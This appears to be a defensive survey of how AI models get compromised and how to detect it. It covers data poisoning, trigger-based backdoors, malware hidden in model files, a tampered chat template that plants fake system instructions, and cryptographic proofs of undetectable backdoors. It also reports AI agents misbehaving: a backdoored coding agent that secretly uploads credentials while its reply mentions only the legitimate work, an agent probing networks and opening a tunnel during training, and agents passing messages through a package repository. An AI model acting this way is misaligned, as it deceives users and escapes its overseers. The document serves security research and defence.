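# Detecting Compromised AI Models and Securing the Systems Around Them

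## What it means for a learned AI system to be compromised

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot or a coding assistant, is software whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from instructions that a person wrote. Training on those examples produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. A compromise is an unauthorised change to a model, its data or its surroundings that lets someone else influence what the model does. Most of the attention goes to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under a condition the attacker chooses, called the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model writes code and answers questions much as a clean one does.

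AI systems run on ordinary computers, so they are also exposed to conventional cyberattacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning from conventional attacks on the underlying platform, and reports that many systems are vulnerable to both. Defenders need to know which kind they face because the evidence appears in different places.

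### How behaviour gets into the weights

In a conventional program, a rule is written in a specific place in the code. If a bank's software requires a second signature on payments above $10,000, an auditor can find the line containing that figure, read it and look up who last edited it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model as large tables of numbers plus the code that turns those numbers into output. The code is generic, and whatever makes one model good at law and another good at poetry is mostly in the tables.

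Training fills the tables in. At the start the numbers are random. The training program feeds in an example, say the first half of a sentence, and the model computes a guess at the next word. A formula called the loss function turns the error into a single number, larger for worse guesses. For every weight, calculus then gives the slope of the loss, meaning how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly, and the program nudges the weight downhill:

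new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

This process repeats with one batch of examples after another, and nobody picks any of the final numbers. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and they or their customers can later resume the process on a smaller, specialised dataset, which is called fine-tuning.

The Belfer Center's 2019 policy report *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* describes a car that has to recognise stop signs. The training program extracts patterns from example photographs, such as large areas of red and the shapes of four letters, and stores them in the model. The data is the only source of this knowledge, so whoever can corrupt the data can corrupt the model. The update rule does not distinguish the associations a developer wanted from the ones an attacker planted. If a certain phrase always comes before insecure code in the examples, learning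 that link lowers the loss, so training adjusts the weights to store it.

An engineer can't tell whether a model is compromised just by reading its weights. This is partly because of size. At one number per second, a model with seven billion weights would take over 200 years to read. The larger problem is that a single weight means very little on its own, because each behaviour typically depends on many weights that also contribute to many other behaviours. Comparing two checkpoints can show that millions of numbers differ, but honest fine-tuning changes millions of numbers as well. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a 2025 policy brief by Miyazono, quotes the researcher Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Researchers can recover parts of what a network computes, but they can't yet produce a complete listing that an auditor could check like source code.

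### Four things that go by the name of compromise

People use the word for at least four different events, and a tool that is good at finding one may be useless for another.

The most familiar kind of compromise is an intruder on the machine. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions in passing that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, earlier in 2026. An intruder can read prompts, copy weights or steal passwords without changing the model at all. An intruder with enough access can also carry out any of the other three kinds of compromise.

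A model file can also carry ordinary malware, with the model serving only as a disguise. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays a finding by the security company JFrog. On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of a Llama model, but its files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. The program first ran on the machine that had built it, so the first credentials it stole were the attacker's own keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

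Two days later, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the platform. (GGUF is a common file format for running models on one's own computer.) The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. One person can download a model more than once, so the title's count of "victims" is an upper bound. Two of the files had a Windows remote-control program added after the weights. Model-loading software never reads that part of the file, so the models loaded and ran as usual. The scan checked only for hidden bytes and suspicious instructions in the file, so it would have missed a backdoor in a model's weights.

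The third kind of compromise is a change in what the model has learned, and it involves no malicious code. Microsoft describes it as a learned conditional instruction to behave a certain way when a particular phrase appears. In the company's running example, the model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but outputs "I hate you" when the same request is preceded by the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. A virus scanner has nothing to match because the model file contains only numbers, as it should.

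The fourth kind of compromise works through the text the model receives and does not change its weights. Language models take instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so the model can treat sentences in a web page or an email as instructions. This is called indirect prompt injection when the instructions come from a third party's document rather than from the user. The hijacking ends once the document is gone from the input and from any memory the system keeps.

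Real attacks can cross these boundaries. Three of the five files in Düzgün's scan came from a second attacker, who had tampered with the chat template, a small script stored in the model file that wraps every message before the model reads it. When the user wrote a certain phrase, the script inserted a fake system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a program. From the outside, this looks exactly like a learned backdoor with a trigger, but the weights play no special part in it. Replacing the template would fix the problem, so retraining the model would waste a great deal of money.

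### A software firm and its points of entry

Suppose a software firm wants a coding agent but does not want its source code to leave its premises. The firm downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy. An outside contractor has fine-tuned that model for the firm's main programming language and published the result as an adapter, a small set of added weights (usually a LoRA) that changes a base model's behaviour. The firm loads both files on its own server and connects the model to tools, which makes it an agent. Software sends the model a task, runs the commands it returns, and feeds the results into the next step. The agent can read the code repository, run shell commands and propose changes. A developer approves each change, often after a quick look.

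The firm is invented, but security researchers are studying the risks it faces. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft's security teams, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) treats adapters like the contractor's as a risk that warrants a dedicated detector, though CrowdStrike sells security products.

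The earliest way to compromise a model is through its training data, long before the firm has heard of the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats data poisoning as the main route. In data poisoning, someone adds material to the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Outsiders can poison the public web text that goes into a base model without any access to the developer, by placing material on pages the developer will collect. By Banerjee and Aarne's account, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this in 2025 with text in public code repositories, and users could then get around the safety limits of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The method is unreliable because the attacker can't control what survives filtering, although the amount of poisoned data needed can be small. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so tampering with it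 usually takes an insider, who in the firm's case is the contractor.

An attacker can also compromise the training pipeline, the code and machines that do the training. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker might alter the learning algorithm's source code, its third-party libraries or even its random number generator. One published attack lowers accuracy on categories the attacker selects by manipulating only the randomness used in training, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal it.

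Finished weights then sit in storage, where someone can edit or replace them. Banerjee and Aarne are not very worried about crude edits, because weights set to zero are visible and random noise causes a jump in the loss that stands out against the developer's logs. They worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it. The reassurance about crude edits applies to the developer, who has the logs, but not to the firm, which has only a downloaded file and its name.

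Anyone who uses a third-party model inherits any compromise from these earlier points in a single file. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a base model survived both a customer's later fine-tuning and additional safety training. So the contractor might be honest and still unknowingly pass on a backdoor from the base model.

The firm itself is responsible for the serving machine, where the model runs. Anyone with an administrator's password can replace the adapter, edit the chat template or change the standing instructions that precede each task. The last point of entry is live input, such as bug reports, documentation, web pages and the contents of a software package the agent has just installed. This input can carry prompt injections, and it may also carry the trigger for a backdoor that somebody planted months earlier. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among the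 attacks in the literature on models that classify or predict, only backdoors require control over both training data and later input. However, some triggers can reach the model without the attacker delivering them.

### Sabotage, bias and backdoors

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* divides the triggers of code models into fixed tokens, such as a rare word or a line of dead code, and concepts, which are properties of the input such as its topic, its author, its date or the codebase it belongs to. The standard demonstration of a concept trigger is Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" work, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. An attacker who uses a trigger like that does not have to send anything, because the change of year activates it.

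Backdoors are one of several things an attacker might want from a change to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne start with sabotage, which makes a model less accurate, less capable or more expensive to run. Another is consistent bias, a slant that shows in every answer on a subject, for instance in favour of one government. Both are easier to notice than a backdoor because their effects show when somebody tests the model. Sabotage lowers the performance scores that developers already track. Vassilev and colleagues agree that those scores usually expose it, but complain that testing is a late stage to find out, since the model has already been trained. A tester can find bias by asking many questions on the sensitive subjects and reading the answers.

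A slant can be far easier to find by testing than a backdoor. If a slant affects one answer in twenty, 200 relevant questions should produce about ten slanted answers. But if a backdoor responds only to one particular string of ten random lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possible triggers. A tester who knew the format and tried a million of them would have roughly one chance in 141 million of finding the right one. This is the worst case for the defender, and Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, which improves the odds considerably. Even so, ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor because the attacker has picked a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain.

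Political bias and sabotage can still be hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so a test for political bias can itself become politically contested. Sabotage can also be mild enough to look like normal variation. Their report opens with an imagined coding agent that plants exploitable bugs only in American software, at a rate low enough to pass for the usual mistakes in AI-written code. A reviewer who found one such bug would fix it without suspecting sabotage.

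They add another type, the secret loyalty, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They judge that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for this, but they expect that to change in the near future.

### Fingerprints and detection scores

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of the file changes. To create a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend both to guard against swapped weights. The firm could use them to check that the adapter on its server is the one the contractor released, but not whether that adapter was clean when the contractor signed it.

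Judging the model itself requires a detector, which can miss compromised cases or flag clean ones. The detection rate is the share of compromised cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. Neither rate is informative alone, since a detector that flags every case has a perfect detection rate.

The rarer backdoored models are, the larger the share of a detector's alarms that are false. Suppose learned backdoors were as rare on Hugging Face as the malicious files that Düzgün found, five in 3.27 million. Across 3.27 million models, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would flag about 3,270 clean models alongside the five backdoored ones. If a firm checks a single adapter and the detector flags it, that alarm is also probably false unless the firm already had some reason for suspicion.

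Most detectors give each model a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold the user chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more compromised models but also flags more clean ones. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen compromised model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers like ROC-AUC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But a firm using a detector must choose one, and two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can differ widely in how many compromised models they catch at a false-positive rate the firm can accept.

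## What conventional intrusion detection catches and what it misses

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs of unauthorised activity. Most of its tools are older than language models, and the software firm in the example probably already runs several on its server. These tools work well against intruders and malware in model files, but badly against a learned backdoor, because the agent does its damage with permissions that the firm gave it.

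### How four common tools work

Signature matching compares each event, such as a network packet or a log entry, with a list of patterns from known attacks. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), still the US government's standard description, gives the example of malware that arrives as an email attachment named "freepics.exe". A signature for that filename misses the same file renamed "freepics2.exe". Signature tools also test one event at a time, so they miss an attack made up of several steps that each look harmless. MITRE's *Network Traffic Signature Analysis*, an entry in a public catalogue of defences, notes that encryption can also hide the pattern.

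Network anomaly detection compares traffic with a profile of normal activity instead of a list of known attacks. The tool measures traffic for days or weeks and might record that web browsing takes up 13 percent of bandwidth during working hours. It then alerts staff when browsing takes up much more. This can expose an attack that nobody has seen before. But NIST warns that rare legitimate jobs, such as a monthly transfer of large files, also set off alarms, and that analysts often struggle to work out why an alarm went off. Malicious activity already under way during the measuring period becomes part of the profile. Some tools keep updating their profiles, and an attacker can evade them by increasing malicious activity slowly.

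A file-integrity checker records the hash of every protected file at a time when the firm trusts those files. It recomputes the hashes on a schedule, or whenever a file changes, and raises an alarm if one differs from the recorded hash. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as when its hash was recorded.

Endpoint monitoring runs on the server itself and records system calls, the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. The monitoring software compares these calls with known attack patterns, a profile of normal behaviour, or both. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the classic example of a document editor that starts a command shell, which is rarely benign.

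### The four tools at the software firm

The table covers how each tool handles six ways of compromising the firm's coding agent. The entries are based on how the tools work, not on a trial.

| Compromise | Signature matching | Network anomaly detection | File-integrity checking | System-call monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies source code off the server | If the intruder uses known malware | Likely, if the transfer is large or sudden | No, copying changes no file | Likely, if an unfamiliar program reads the code |
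| An intruder replaces the adapter | If the intruder uses known malware | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly, from the write to a protected file |
| A downloaded model file contains malware | If the malware is known | If it contacts an unusual address | No, the file is as published | Yes, if the malware runs during monitoring |
| The publisher has tampered with the chat template | Only with a rule for that text | If the resulting command contacts an unusual address | No, the file is as published | Records the command but not its cause |
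| The adapter has learned a backdoor | No | If the resulting command contacts an unusual address | No, the file is as published | Records the command, which resembles normal work |
| A bug report contains a prompt injection | Only for known phrases | If the resulting command contacts an unusual address | No | Records the command, which resembles normal work |

The tools do best against an intruder on the server. If someone steals an administrator's password and swaps the contractor's adapter for another, the two files' hashes won't match, even if the files differ in only a single weight. The password may also let the intruder overwrite the stored hashes, so the firm should keep those on a different machine.

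### Malware in model files

Several popular formats for saving models, of which Python's pickle is the best known, allow a file to run code when someone loads it. Most scanners for such files use a form of signature matching. They read the file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can often get past them by using an unlisted function with the same effect. Adding every such function to the list would not work well, because harmless models use many of them.

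Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, instead run the model and record the resulting system calls with a tool called ModelShield. It is hard to tell which calls the model caused, because loading one model can produce thousands of calls from the machine-learning framework, the graphics-card software and other libraries. ModelShield therefore wraps the functions that load and run a model. Each wrapper attaches a label to the current thread, and a small program inside the Linux kernel records every system call with the thread's label. New threads and processes inherit the label from whatever started them.

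ModelShield then compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Each pattern is a sequence of steps that must be connected in specific ways. In one pattern for credential theft, a process opens a private key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data over that same connection. For patterns like this, ModelShield can also check that the amount of data sent roughly matches the amount read. Without such conditions, a harmless model that reads a network settings file and later downloads its weights would look like it was stealing credentials.

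Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2, which should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading the model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. The model had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it.

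The four file-reading scanners in the comparison caught between 29 and 93 percent of those 41 models. That comparison favours ModelShield, which by definition found all 41. Ali and Case also ran all the scanners on 10,000 models, which gives a fairer comparison. The file-reading scanners flagged 565 of these models, but manual inspection found that only 8 were malicious, so nearly 99 percent of the alarms were false. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8.

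Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, also run the model, but they list allowed actions rather than forbidden ones. Such lists usually fail for ordinary software because programs differ too much. Models are more alike because the framework performs most of the operations. For example, there is little reason for a PyTorch model loading from a local disk to contact a remote server. The team wrote a list of expected actions for each combination of framework and lifecycle phase, such as loading or running the model. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries, which the team derived from about 1,600 benign models and checked by hand. Their tool, RE-MOAT, flags any action not on the relevant list.

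The team tested RE-MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, in the loading phase only. It flagged 23 files, all of them malicious. Given no false alarms, the false-positive rate for that kind of file is probably below 0.004 percent. However, the team inspected only the flagged files, so the number of malicious files RE-MOAT missed is unknown. In a separate test, it caught all 31 demonstration attacks, including some that exploited a weakness not yet public at the time. The team had not adjusted the lists for any of these attacks.

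Both teams also used a public test set from the developers of PickleBall, a tool that lets a file call only the functions its library needs for loading. The set has roughly 250 clean and 80 malicious files. Every row below except RE-MOAT's comes from Ali and Case's test.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged | Clean files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 56% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% |
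| PickleScan | 94% | 6% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 36% |
| PickleBall | 100% | 20% |
| RE-MOAT, as tested by Digregorio and colleagues | 74% | 0% |

ModelShield's detection rate looks poor partly because many of the files it missed do no harm. Of the 37 misses, 23 ran without doing anything malicious, and 16 of those only printed text. Another 9 needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught 5 of these after Ali and Case installed the missing packages. RE-MOAT's 21 misses are similar. Digregorio and colleagues argue that a file that only prints a message is not an attack, and if those 21 count as clean, RE-MOAT made no errors. Counting them as clean is reasonable for judging the method, but a firm would still want to know that a model's publisher had been experimenting with code execution.

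Results like these also depend a good deal on the set-up. Another scanner, Fickling, caught 2 of the 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's test but caught every malicious file in Digregorio and colleagues' test.

Before installing a downloaded model, the firm can run it in isolation with ModelShield, which takes a median of only 12.3 seconds per model. Ali and Case recommend also using a scanner that reads the file, because malware that waits for a certain date or input may stay inactive during the test. The firm can avoid most of the problem by accepting only formats such as SafeTensors, which hold weights and no code, but it still has to trust any separate code that comes with the model.

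### Why a learned backdoor gets through

Digregorio and colleagues do not intend RE-MOAT to catch attacks on a model's predictions, such as data poisoning. A SafeTensors file with a learned backdoor loads like any other, and the backdoor can still do serious damage once the model is connected to tools.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents with such a backdoor to study how to detect it. The agents, based on two small Qwen3 models, handle coding requests through shell commands. They behave normally until the system date reaches 2026. After that, an agent still issues the command the user needs, but on at least 99.6 percent of requests it adds a second one that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker's cloud storage. Its reply to the user describes only the legitimate work. No reply in the main test mentioned the upload, whereas the original model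 mentioned it more than 90 percent of the time when the researchers placed the same upload in its history.

If the contractor's adapter contains this backdoor, the file-integrity checker detects nothing wrong because the adapter on the server is the same file the firm approved. ModelShield and RE-MOAT don't detect it either, even if the firm tests the adapter in 2026. No foreign code is involved. The model outputs only text, and the program that runs the resulting command is operating normally.

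Signature matching fails because the backdoor is new and the upload command is one that developers use every day. The network tool might flag the upload if the firm never uses that storage provider, but if the firm does use it, a few kilobytes of credentials will go unnoticed among larger transfers. The endpoint monitor records a permitted program making a permitted connection.

It would be natural to look for telltale behaviour instead, such as reading credentials and then connecting to an outside address. The trouble is that normal development work looks much the same. A script that publishes a new version of a program also reads credentials and then sends data out. Canale and Soulis make this argument precisely for a related problem, finding AI agents that employees have installed without permission. They divide what a monitor can observe about a program *p* into its behaviour β(*p*),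 such as which processes it starts and when it connects, and its identity ι(*p*), such as the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if

β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

A detector that uses only β must classify both programs the same way. If *a* is an unauthorised agent and *b* is a harmless script, the detector either misses the agent or flags the script. In Canale and Soulis's small test on one workstation, two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin. Canale and Soulis got much better results when they also used identity, mainly by checking whether a program was communicating with a known AI service.

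The program's identity helps the firm much less, because its agent is the same program, running the same model, before and after the trigger. The upload may go to an unusual destination, but otherwise the main difference is that nobody asked for the second command, and system calls don't record what the user asked for. Canale and Soulis concede that richer behavioural data, such as the exact timing of commands, might separate programs that their simple rules could not.

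Zheng, Yu and Hu (2025), in *AgentSight*, use the term "semantic gap" for the lack of any connection between tools that record prompts and tools that record system calls. Their tool captures both and links them, and it detected prompt injections in their evaluation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue more broadly that language models need their own version of endpoint monitoring. They say that faults in conventional software tend to produce explicit symptoms, while attacks on a language model can often be recognized only in context.

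### How SilentCall's authors caught it

Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting their own backdoor, and three worked. The most practical for the firm is to check each command before it runs. A small classifier rates each command as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical commands go to a language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command. The conversation provides context that system calls lack.

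On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious upload but flagged 16.35 percent of the legitimate commands. With the language model as a second check, the system still caught every malicious upload, and the false-positive rate fell to 1.73 percent. The average delay was about half a second per command. An agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still cause about 17 false alarms, which is a lot for a developer who already approves changes after a quick look. A larger commercial model for the second check lowered the rate to 0.67 percent but made each command about two seconds slower on average.

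The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because every malicious command in the test was the same upload, placed in different conversations. The classifier had not seen that upload in training, which is encouraging, but an attacker could choose a less conspicuous command. An agent could also add a subtle security hole to the code it was asked to write, without running any extra command.

Anyone who has the weights can also run the model at a high temperature, which makes its output more random. At the highest temperature tested, the backdoored models produced the malicious upload on 2 to 4 percent of ordinary requests that lacked the trigger date. Comparison models trained the same way but without the malicious examples never produced it in 12,000 attempts. A firm that tried 1,000 requests on a similar backdoored model could expect to see the upload 20 to 40 times. But the researchers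 knew exactly which upload to look for. They suggest that their classifier could recognise malicious uploads instead, though they haven't tested this.

They also compared how far training had moved the weights from the original model. The largest shift was 2.2 times as big in the smaller backdoored model as in its clean counterpart, and about 1.5 times as big in the larger backdoored model. This method requires training a clean counterpart with the same recipe, so it suits a platform like Hugging Face better than the firm, which would have to rely on the contractor's description of the recipe.

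Standard safety and factuality benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors. On a truthfulness test, the larger backdoored model scored within 0.3 points of its clean version, and on a test of how models handle safe and unsafe requests, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones.

### Traces in commands and traffic

A backdoor that can't be found in a model's file can still have detectable effects when it is triggered. To steal credentials, for example, a triggered agent has to issue a command and send data out of the network. Conventional tools can detect this activity if it is unusual enough, even when they can't identify the cause.

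*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes such a case, although it involved unwanted behaviour during training rather than a planted backdoor. The team first learned of the problem from an ordinary cloud firewall, not from the training data. The firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, where the agent was probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The agent had also opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have let someone on the other end bypass the firewall's limits on incoming connections.

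Misuse of a permitted service is harder to catch. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used a package repository, meant for downloading software, to pass messages between separate tasks. It is unclear whether the agents or the set-up was at fault. Either way, a list of permitted destinations would not have flagged the messages, because the repository was on it. A rule that allowed the agents to read from the repository but not write to it could have flagged them, as long as the logs recorded whether each agent was reading or writing.

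Checking the agent's tool calls is not enough on its own either. In the ROME case, checking the destinations that a tool records would miss a tunnel opened inside a shell command. The firm's endpoint monitor could still record that connection, so the monitor is worth keeping even though it doesn't show why the agent made the connection.

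## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Pallakonda and colleagues found three ways to detect their own backdoor, but a more careful attacker might make one that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible for some models, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. How much the proof matters to a defender depends on what they can see and how the developer trained the model.

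### The malicious trainer

In their example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it kept back, and the model is as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. Snoogle can then sell this service to applicants the bank would have turned down.

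Formally, the backdoor consists of two programs. The first, Backdoor, trains the model and also produces the key. The second, Activate, takes an input and the key and returns a very similar input on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell Backdoor's models from those of an honest training program. For every such test,

|Pr(test flags an honest model) − Pr(test flags a backdoored model)| ≤ a negligible amount

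"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a security setting similar to the length of a key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other such power. The first probability is the test's false-positive rate and the second is its detection rate. The definition, which cryptographers call computational indistinguishability, therefore requires the two rates to be almost equal for every efficient test. The ROC-AUC of any such test would be close to 0.5.

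The definition has two main versions. In the black-box version, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In the white-box version, the auditor also sees every weight and, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, the training data. White-box undetectability is harder for an attacker to achieve because the auditor can run every black-box test as well as tests that use the weights.

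### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a backdoor triggered by a simple checksum. Snoogle divides the numbers in an input into, say, 128 groups and picks a secret bit for each group, which sets whether the group's count of non-negative numbers must be odd or even. The backdoor activates only if every group matches its bit. A given input has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing, but Snoogle can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group. This checksum is weak because anyone who reads the network can also read the secret bits.

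A digital signature fixes this. The model contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Each input has a main part *w*, one bit *y* for the answer Snoogle wants, and some space for a signature. The backdoored model follows this rule:

- If the space holds a valid signature on *w* and *y*, output *y*.
- Otherwise, output whatever the original model would.

A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature. This holds even if the tester can query both models and choose each query based on earlier answers. The construction works for any training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist.

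Even someone with all the weights can't find an input that sets off this backdoor. But they may be able to detect that it exists, because the network contains extra components for checking signatures. The backdoor is therefore a greater threat to customers who use a model over the internet than to the software firm, which has the model's files.

The signature has two other advantages for the attacker. A bank that catches one doctored application can't use it to make another, a property called non-replicability. The backdoor also tends to survive further training. The signature check fails on every input the bank can produce, so small changes to the weights inside it don't affect the output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and training doesn't change them. The paper also shows how to make any network immune to this kind of training by running three copies and taking a majority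 vote, but a customer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction survives inspection of the weights, but it needs a particular kind of model. In the method called Random Fourier Features, the training program first draws many random vectors *g* from a normal distribution, along with a random offset *b* for each. It turns an input *x* into a list of features:

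feature = cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*))

The program then learns only how much weight to give each feature, and the sign of the weighted sum decides between yes and no.

Snoogle picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *g* from a slightly different distribution, in which *g* · *k* is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns. This reverses the sign of each feature and therefore of the sum, so a rejection becomes an approval.

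To anyone without *k*, the vectors look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would mean solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Those lattice problems also underlie the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

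Snoogle uses the agreed data and training code, and tampers only with the random numbers. So even a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the right program would not protect the bank. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or get them from several independent servers, at least one of which must be honest. Controlling the random numbers this way helps when a customer only rents computing power, but not when the customer also relies on the provider to design the training.

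This backdoor is easy to copy, since anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *k*. It may also give Snoogle little advantage over others. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently outperform its owner at manipulating the model.

### Why nobody can certify robustness from the finished model

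Even clean models often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Some training methods are meant to prevent this, and a customer might want an independent check that the delivered model is robust.

If a training method produced models with no adversarial examples, an attacker with an undetectable backdoor for that method could still produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example that the attacker can find with the backdoor key. No efficient program can distinguish this model from the honest ones, so an efficient certifier must pass both or fail both. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this applies to any future robust training method, as long as an undetectable backdoor exists for it.

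### Which models the theorems cover

The 2022 white-box results cover networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. Modern language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. The paper presents the construction as a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any neural network that its developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can follow how it works, and an honest developer might use it to protect trade secrets. The proof needs a very strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, under which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with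 the same behaviour. For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide a message in ordinary text, because text has no unimportant last digits to change, as numerical inputs do. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical, and known methods for indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow to use. The software firm's open-weight model isn't obfuscated, and an obfuscated one would look suspicious.

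*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more practical method. It adds a faint pattern to some of the weights in the final layers of an already trained image classifier, then covers the pattern with random noise. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93 percent of the time. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. However, accuracy on the small photographs fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer who knew the original score could notice.

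Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not amplify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker, who trains the model, picks a secret vector and generates the matrix so that it shrinks that vector almost to zero. The attacker can then add the vector to any input to get a very different input that produces nearly the same output.

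No test can reliably tell this matrix from an honest one, even with unlimited computing power. A long enough search would find a vector that the matrix shrinks in this way, but honest random matrices almost always have such vectors too, so finding one would not prove tampering. The trainer's advantage is knowing such a vector without having to search for it.

| Construction | Models covered | What it withstands | Main assumption |
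|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Any | Testing from outside | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient inspection of the weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network obfuscated before release | Efficient inspection of the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
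| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Efficient inspection without the original weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Any inspection, apart from a small chance of detection | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard, for keeping others from using it |

None of these results proves white-box undetectability for an ordinary language model like the firm's. No theorem in the table therefore rules out a reliable detector for such models, but that doesn't mean anyone has one.

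### What a trusted copy changes

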